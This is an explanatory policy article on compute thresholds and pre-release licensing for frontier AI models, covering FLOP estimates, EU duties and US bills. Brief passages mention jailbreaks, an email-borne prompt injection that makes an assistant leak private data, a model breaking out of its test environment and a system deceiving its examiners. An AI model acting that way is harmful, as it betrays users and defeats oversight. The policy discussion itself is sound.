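# Compute thresholds and licences for AI models: regulating AI before release

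## Training compute and the points at which the law can act

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal rule places a duty on an AI model's developer. The duty can range from notifying a regulator to waiting for permission. President Biden set the first such threshold in October 2023, in an executive order on AI that his successor later revoked. By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for models already in operation, described compute thresholds as broadly established in the regulatory practice of advanced economies.

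Compute thresholds are part of a dispute about when the law should act. The law usually applies to a product when someone sells it or when it hurts someone. Some people think the most powerful AI models need rules earlier, before release or even before training. They propose using training compute both to trigger those rules and to identify who must follow them. Others accept early rules but oppose requiring a permit, and still others think the law should not regulate development.

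### What training compute measures

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs batches of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the text that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

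FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which a chip performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at that rate for a week. Rules about models use the total, while rules about data centres may use the rate because they concern what the machines could do. The 2023 executive order contained one rule of each kind.

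For most language models anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires in training. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula as one way for developers to check whether they have crossed a threshold in EU law.

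Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches the figure that Meta published. The result lies nearly four times above the line of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and well below the line of 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have preferred. Llama 3.1 is an old model by the standards of the field and tells us nothing about the current frontier. It makes a good illustration because Meta disclosed both inputs, which many developers keep to themselves.

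A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

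A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of Llama's size would take ten thousand such chips about three months. This method matters for enforcement because a company that rents out chips can supply most of these numbers without seeing the model or its data.

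Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so the true figure for a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be above or below 10²⁵.

### What goes into the count

The Llama figure covers only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Post-training is the later rounds that teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or improve at particular skills such as coding. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that it usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs. A single answer takes very little, but a popular model serves so many people that the total can exceed the compute used in training. The threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* all count training compute and attach no duty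 to inference. This gap matters if, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues, extra inference can make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it.

Lawmakers have to decide which stages of training to count, and there is no agreed standard. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Their main reason is that scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and a model's error rate, describe only pre-training. They add that developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would burden many firms for little gain in accuracy.

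The EU chose the wider count and includes all computation that raises a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission says this includes generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. If a developer generates 100 samples for its own use and keeps the best 10, the compute used for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that taught the researchers something but did not improve the model. The compute used to train a "parent" model is also excluded, even when a developer distils that model by using it to teach a smaller one. Two models of similar ability can therefore have quite different official compute totals.

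### From the chip to the harm

The law can act at many points in the making and use of an AI model, starting before the model exists. A manufacturer makes specialised chips, and a company installs thousands of them in a data centre. A developer, who may own the data centre or rent space in it, trains the model there and then tests it. Often the developer then uses the model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, while nobody outside has access.

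A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the parameters as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, as Meta did with Llama. The choice matters to regulators because a developer can shut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall one it has published. After release, other firms build the model into products, and some uses of those products cause harm.

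Upstream regulation applies before a model is released. It includes export controls on chips, registers of data centres, know-your-customer checks on those who rent large amounts of compute, and duties on training, testing or internal use. A requirement to get permission for release is also upstream, because it applies before the public has the model. Downstream regulation covers use and harm, such as limits on automated hiring or the right of an injured person to sue. One statute can contain both. The EU's AI Act regulates AI in recruitment and education whatever the size of the model, and separately places duties on developers of the largest models.

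Heim and Koessler, who are among the main advocates of using training compute in upstream regulation, see little place for it downstream. A hiring tool can discriminate even if its training cost little, and a model of any size can infringe copyright. They conclude that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies a modest use for it even in court, where a judge might treat heavy training compute as one sign that a developer could have foreseen a harm.

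Compute appeals to regulators mostly because it can be estimated early. Before a training run begins, there is no model to test and there are no users to count, but the developer has already reserved the chips and knows roughly how long they will run. The European Commission relies on this. It expects developers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, to notify it within two weeks. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chip time for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, and a run of 10²⁵ a tenth of that, at what they called an optimistic rental price. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most small firms, at least until chips get cheaper.

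### The ladder of duties

Once a government has chosen which models to regulate, it must decide what to require of their developers. The proposed requirements can be ranked roughly from weak to strong.

| Duty | What it involves | What happens if the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells an authority about a model or a training run | Work goes on |
| Published safety plan | The developer states publicly how it will look for dangers and limit them | Work goes on |
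| Outside audit | Independent examiners check the model or the developer's conduct | Work goes on |
| Emergency order | An official or a court stops a particular model because of an imminent danger | Work goes on until an order comes |
| Licence to release | The developer obtains permission before outsiders get the model | The model stays inside the company |
| Licence to train | The developer obtains permission before the run starts | The run does not start |
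| Ban above a size | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute | No run of that size takes place |

The last column shows that the main break is between the emergency order and the licence to release. A developer may proceed unless someone intervenes on every rung up to and including the emergency order, but after that it must wait for consent. An agency with too few staff therefore lets a dangerous model through under a system of emergency orders, but holds up a harmless one under a system of licences. The order of the rungs is otherwise only approximate, since a company that receives an emergency order halfway through a product launch may well suffer more than one that applied for a licence and got it.

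A government can hold considerable power over AI models without requiring a licence to release them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission of a large model but need not apply for permission to release it. A developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

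A compute threshold settles which models a rule covers, and a licence is one of the things the rule can then require. People often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* collects proposals that attach thresholds to requirements of almost every degree of strictness. A framework from the US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have required notice, evaluation and a licence before deployment for models above a threshold. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, another American proposal, had tiers. Developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmark tests, while developers of larger ones would submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Some authors would add a ceiling above which nobody may train at all, with an exception for, among others, a multinational consortium working on safety. One can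 therefore support a threshold while opposing every kind of licence, or support licences without a compute threshold, for instance by licensing data centres or by using an entity-based rule that covers any company whose spending on AI research exceeds some amount.

How far the law should rely on training compute depends on the point at which it acts. Heim and Koessler propose using the compute threshold as a first filter. Crude measures like this would trigger light, provisional duties, while burdensome or final decisions would wait for better evidence, such as tests of what a model can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* takes the same view of deployment, arguing that compute should determine which models are evaluated and that the evaluation should determine whether they may be released.

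That scheme suits a licence to release, because examiners then have a finished model to test. It suits a licence to train much less well, because before the run an official has only the planned compute, the developer's record and security arrangements, and perhaps a forecast of test scores extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission already accepts such forecasts as evidence when a developer contests a model's classification. A ban above a compute threshold relies on compute alone. The strictest duties therefore depend most on the crudest measure, and their supporters need to show either that compute is closely linked to danger or that wrongly restricting some safe models is justified.

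### Three positions and five questions

On the first view, developers of the most powerful models should need a licence before release or before training, because some harms would come too fast or too early for any later remedy. On the second, developers would not need permission, but they would have to disclose what they are building, publish safety plans and admit auditors, and the government could halt a model in an emergency. On the third, legislators should regulate what people do with AI and make those responsible for harm pay for it, without supervising how anyone trains a model.

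Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a society should accept for faster progress, but much of it depends on five questions that evidence can at least narrow. The first is whether models have done harm before release, during training, testing or internal use. If they have, rules that begin at release start too late. The second is whether training compute still identifies the dangerous models, which determines whether a threshold catches the right ones. The third is whether a developer can keep a large training run secret, since any upstream rule assumes that it cannot. The fourth is whether the rules can reach a training run that is visible but takes place abroad or is run by people who don't intend to comply. The fifth is how much government control over releases would delay models, favour established companies and give officials power they may misuse.

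## The case for requiring a licence before a model is trained or released

An airline needs a government's permission before it carries passengers, and a drug company needs it before it sells a new medicine. Supporters of licensing want a similar rule for the most powerful AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument. It is a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, not all of whom endorsed every claim in it. They would consider requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one, but only if evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Those who propose licences in 2026 generally believe that models have since become dangerous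 enough to justify them.

### Why rules on use might come too late

Many AI laws apply to particular settings, such as policing or power grids. Anderljung and colleagues think these laws are useful but would miss some of the worst risks, because developers cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do, reliably stop people from misusing it, or keep it from spreading.

It is hard to predict which skills a model will gain in training. As compute grows, its overall error rate falls smoothly, but a particular skill can improve suddenly. Language models have abruptly learned to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real such jumps are, as the paper acknowledges. The argument doesn't depend on them, though, because people also find new abilities in models that are already on sale. Users discovered that a model solves more problems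 when asked to reason step by step. Customers fine-tune models on their own data, and programmers connect them to search engines and calculators. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, so the first person to discover a dangerous skill may be someone whom no sector's rules cover.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless might contain text that makes an AI assistant send the recipient's private data to a stranger. Better safeguards would reduce these failures but would not end misuse, because the same skill often serves good and bad purposes. A model that drafts a company's newsletter can also draft propaganda, and a developer who blocks propaganda will usually make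 the model less useful for newsletters.

The spread of models matters because training one costs far more than running it. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so far more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how quickly models spread. Meta offered the parameters of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that the imitation fell short of ChatGPT. Rivals can also develop comparable models independently. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it on many tests.

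These difficulties compound one another. A developer could release a model without knowing it was dangerous, fail to block the dangerous use once someone found it, and by then be unable to retrieve the copies.

The first difficulty, that nobody can test for every capability, also counts against licensing, because government examiners will miss some capabilities too. The white paper cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that some of a model's abilities become known only after a million people have used it. Supporters can reply that an authority should license releases in stages and withdraw permission if users find something alarming. That would work only for a model kept on its developer's servers, not for an open-weight model. The argument for licensing is therefore stronger for publishing a model's weights than for selling access to it.

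### Why a later penalty cannot repair the damage

A carmaker can recall faulty cars, but a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copied its parameters. The parameters are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. A court can fine the developer or order it to take down its own copy, but neither measure removes the copies on other people's computers.

Penalties can still prevent harm if fear of them makes developers careful. But they don't deter a developer who does not know about the dangerous capability, and they deter only weakly when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Imagine a company worth $10 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $100 million. On average, the company would lose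 money by spending $1 billion on a precaution that removes the risk, even though this would spare society an expected loss of $10 billion. The threat of punishment may also not deter a criminal or foreign government that does harm with a stolen copy of the model.

Supporters of licensing conclude that wrongly releasing a dangerous open-weight model is worse than wrongly holding back a safe one, because an authority can release the safe model a few months later but cannot recall the dangerous one. This is a good reason to wait if examiners have useful tests to run in the meantime. Otherwise, a licence only postpones the same risk. Waiting also delays the benefits of open release, which Anderljung and colleagues call an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics study large models. They compare a temporary restriction to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw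 secret until the company has had time to fix it.

A thief can copy a model before its developer releases it, so a licence that applies only at release would come too late to require better security. Anderljung and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for considering a licence for development as well.

### Why compute makes a licence workable

A licence is useful only if the authority can find the people who need one. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power offers a way to do so because of four properties:

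- It is detectable. A large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
- It is quantifiable. Governments can count chips and measure, report and verify what they can do.
- A small number of companies dominate several of the steps by which the chips are made.

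The manufacture of a chip illustrates the last property. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, has no factory to make them, so it sends its designs to a chipmaker, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC uses light to print the circuits in layers onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines for this. Packaging then joins the finished processors to stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, and a cloud company or an AI developer installs the servers in a data centre.

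A government with influence over a few of these companies could learn who is buying chips in bulk, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility. It could also affect who gets the chips, and therefore what models are built, which they call allocation. A licensing law could use both by requiring chip sellers to report large orders and cloud companies to refuse to host a training run above the threshold unless the customer held a licence. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress would have had a similar reach, creating an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented cloud computing.

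No single country contains the whole chip supply chain, so an American or European licence would depend on cooperation from the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The four properties affect only whether licensing is feasible, and the reason to require a licence has to come from the dangers of the models.

### One training run through a full licensing scheme

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold American lawmakers have tended to favour. With 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the run would take about 70 days and would pass 10²⁶ FLOP on the 24th day. The scheme described here combines parts of several proposals, most of them from Anderljung and colleagues, with some details added for illustration.

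The developer registers the training run some weeks before it starts, telling the authority how much compute it plans to use, where the chips are and who owns them. The data centre's operator files its own record. Registration is meant to catch developers the authority did not know about, and a mismatch between the two filings would expose a developer that had understated the size of a run.

The developer then applies for a licence to train. The authority has no model to examine yet, but it can inspect the building, the computer network and the list of employees who could copy the parameters. Anderljung and colleagues suggest guarding against theft and carelessness by requiring applicants to secure the model, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before the run begins. They point to a precedent in the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories that hold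 certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, vet the people who handle them and admit inspectors.

During a training run, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. A licence could require the developer to pause training at set points, say at 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while examiners test the latest copy for skill at hacking, weapons design or deception. If a result exceeded an agreed limit, training would not resume until security had improved. This is meant to catch an unexpected capability while the model is still in one guarded place. The tests may well understate the danger, because the unfinished model has not been through post-training.

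OpenAI called for something close to a licence requirement in September 2026, when it said that developers should have to produce a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Such a rule would in effect be a licence requirement if an official had to accept the safety case before the run could continue, but it would be closer to notification if the developer only had to write and file it.

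On day 70 the run ends, and the company's engineers want to use the model to write software. A licence that covered only release would not cover this use. Anderljung and colleagues argue that the line between development and deployment is blurred, because companies use models internally and have hired testers try them long before release. A company might even never release a model and sell only its output. Requiring permission for internal use would be meant to prevent harm that can happen without any customers, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. The authority might first allow the model to run only on an isolated network, and later allow supervised work on the company's own code.

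The developer then needs permission to release the model. Outside experts test the finished model and try to defeat its safeguards. Depending on what they find, the authority could allow unrestricted release, require extra protections, or refuse release. This step is meant to prevent misuse by the public. The authority would have reason to require much stronger evidence before letting the developer publish the parameters than before letting it sell access, because only the decision to allow sales can be reversed.

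After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. When someone finds a technique that makes the model markedly more capable, the developer repeats the risk assessment. Supporters argue that models can have unexpected capabilities, so the earlier tests will sometimes miss something important, which monitoring should catch.

If new evidence about a model is serious enough, the authority revokes the licence and the developer shuts off access. Financial regulators can already revoke banks' licences. Revocation protects the public only if the developer still controls the model, so under a scheme that allowed open-weight release, the authority would have to make the right decision before the weights were released.

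At most of these stages the authority needs staff who understand models roughly as well as the developer does. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without such staff may end up serving the companies it supervises. They also wrote in 2023 that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The comparison with medicines is weakest here, because a drug regulator can rely on long-established clinical trial methods.

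### Who has proposed licences

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea wide publicity on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Jason Matheny, who then ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called for a licensing regime around the same time. He said it should cover both the models and the compute behind them, and that models above a certain size and capability should not circulate freely. Anderljung and colleagues, who quote his remarks, also cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

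In September 2023 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework set no compute threshold.

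Two years later the same senators introduced a much milder bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and parameters. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered system, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

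Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before they reach the market. The bill does impose a duty to cooperate with testing, but it does not require a model to pass. A developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could release a model with alarming results. The ban on deployment also does not cover internal use, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The bill mentions licensing only as a subject on which the department must make recommendations to Congress within 360 days. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because of its penalties, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation.

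The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no further action as of June 2026. The office of Senator Blackburn, a Republican, has included the same testing programme in a larger draft bill. For now the American arrangement is voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created a process through which developers can share models with the government before release.

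The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which would act as a licence (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public.

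The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, the date given by both Stan and Roll Call. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, but on that day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the legislation as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors announced the introduction in a later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

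The compute threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the figure in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Stan takes the 10²⁵ figure from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Their shorter summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not include it, which may be why other reports omit it. In the EU, developers who cross the threshold must give notice and manage risks, but they can keep working. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop the work, apparently including any new training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024.

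The permanent ban depends on capability instead of compute, and its wording changed in September. The first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while the release of 23 September refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. A system that only matched human performance would fall within the earlier wording but perhaps not the later one. This difference could matter soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day of the first announcement OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

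Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A prohibition on superintelligence probably needs to cover such precursors, because a regulator must act before the forbidden system exists. But the ban is hard to draft. A model that can bluff at cards can deceive a human, so a literal reading might cover a good deal of ordinary software.

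Representative Pramila Jayapal published a different scheme, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide for smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies would have to prove that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before releasing them. They would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could order them to use. Many of the other conditions, such as union seats on boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, concern economic power more than dangerous models. The framework does not define an "AI company", so it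 is hard to say how many businesses it would cover.

| Proposal | What it would license or forbid | Trigger | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No deployment unless the developer takes part in federal testing; no need to pass | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | At least $1 million a day | In the Senate since 29 September 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI, then charters and approval before release | Capability for the ban; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | Introduced 23 September 2026 |
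| National AI Charter Act | Charter to operate; approval before release of high-risk systems | Being an AI company, with approval by Congress from $1 billion in value | Civil penalties; orders to break up companies that abuse market dominance | Framework published 1 October 2026, not yet a bill |

None of these proposals looks close to becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

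### A gate that opens and a lasting ban

People who want a licence and people who want a ban disagree about what a safety test could prove, though they are often grouped together. Altman, Jayapal, and Anderljung and colleagues expect models to be released once they have met certain conditions, which assumes that examiners can learn to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. Casar draws on the same idea when he defends the licensing half of his bill. He told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk.

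Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence doubt that the risk is worth taking. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. A good test result would not reassure someone who believes this if the system could deceive its examiners.

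Proposals for a prohibition that could end fall between the two. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) to halt data centre construction quotes two of them. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A later statement, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely. Progress in safety research would bring the end of that prohibition closer, but not the end of a permanent ban, which only a new law could lift.

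A restriction on AI development can also stay in place for reasons unrelated to safety. Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would therefore prolong the pause, even if he wanted AI development to go faster.

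## The case for disclosure, audits and emergency powers without a licence

Many people who want AI rules to begin before release still oppose licences. They think a government should know what the largest developers are building, require them to accept outside audits, and be able to stop a dangerous model. Unless the government uses that power, they would let developers train and release models without permission.

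US securities law works similarly. A company listed on a stock exchange must publish audited accounts, but it doesn't need the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve its products. If the commission sees signs of serious trouble, it can suspend trading in the company's shares for up to ten business days.

One reason to prefer this approach is that waiting for permission delays even harmless models. Another is that officials may not yet know enough to make sensible licensing decisions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that arguably the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are. Disclosure does this directly. A supporter of licensing would answer that when a catastrophe is possible, the same ignorance is a reason to wait.

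### Compute as a first filter

Even without a licence requirement, the law has to say which developers must disclose what. Heim and Koessler argue for using a compute threshold to make this first selection, but generally not to decide what precautions a model needs. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks, which also depend on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can withstand an attack.

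Under their scheme, a developer that plans to cross the threshold notifies the regulator, then tests the model and assesses its risks. The results determine whether the model needs, say, stronger security or limits on who can use it. The threshold therefore shows the regulator which models might be dangerous and makes their developers pay to find out whether they are. A regulator could also require some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, provided it can lift those requirements if tests show they are unnecessary.

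Heim and Koessler accept that other measures, such as capability tests and the number of users, track risk better. But compute can be estimated before training, when neither of those is available. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that trains with less of it to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which is partly the purpose of the rule.

A compute threshold can catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and the case for disclosure without a licence deals well only with the first error. A developer whose harmless model is caught must pay for a notice and some tests, which is a much smaller burden than a long wait for a licence. But a dangerous model that the threshold misses never reaches the later, better tests that could correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators revise the threshold and combine it with other measures. Better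 algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Regulators would have reason to raise it if evidence showed that the models above it are safe, or if cheaper computing brought small firms within its reach.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should use an entity-based rule, which targets developers, instead of compute thresholds. Ball had criticised compute thresholds before they wrote the paper, and he later joined the White House science office. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American developers are at the frontier.

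Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds partly because advances in training and inference will make them obsolete. But they would doubt even a threshold that still tracked capability, because the law would have to define training compute exactly. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so the law must say whether the repeated work counts twice. A model might go on learning after release, and its training compute would keep growing. Or a model above the threshold might design a more efficient successor that falls below it, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the successor too. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that these questions are unanswerable, but they worry that different states would answer them differently, that companies would favour whatever answer kept them under the threshold, and that regulators would end up auditing compute calculations.

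Defining a new model is just as awkward, because developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law that requires a report on each new model must say how large a change has to be before it counts. A rule that applies to companies rather than models avoids this problem by having the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, the developer would also report big decisions, whatever it called them.

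Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. The developer has removed dangerous biological data from one, a highly capable agent, but not from the other, which is much weaker. Each model might not be very dangerous alone, but the two could be if used together.

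Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that applying the law to any model that shows a dangerous capability would reward developers for not looking for one. A company could stay outside the law by avoiding tests that might reveal such a capability.

They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. With drugs, it makes sense to regulate each product, because little that a company does after shipping a pill can make it more dangerous. The bank comparison fits a model that runs on its developer's servers, where security and monitoring matter every day. It fits an open-weight model less well, because a published model is more like the pill.

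A company might try to avoid a spending rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in so small an industry. They say they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to firms far behind the frontier, although they think the leading companies would need special rules even then.

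Their case is more convincing about what the duties should cover than about what should trigger them. Spending also needs a definition, and their sample wording depends partly on whether the research aims at human-like reasoning, which a company could dispute. They allow for a compromise in which training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP triggers duties that cover the whole company. They would also accept anything from simple disclosure to the kind of supervision that nuclear power plants receive, and do not say which they prefer.

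### From an executive order to state laws

President Biden's 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, used compute in roughly the way Heim and Koessler recommend. Developers working on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train had to report to the federal government, but did not need its approval. They had to disclose their current and planned training, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal statute preserved the reporting duty.

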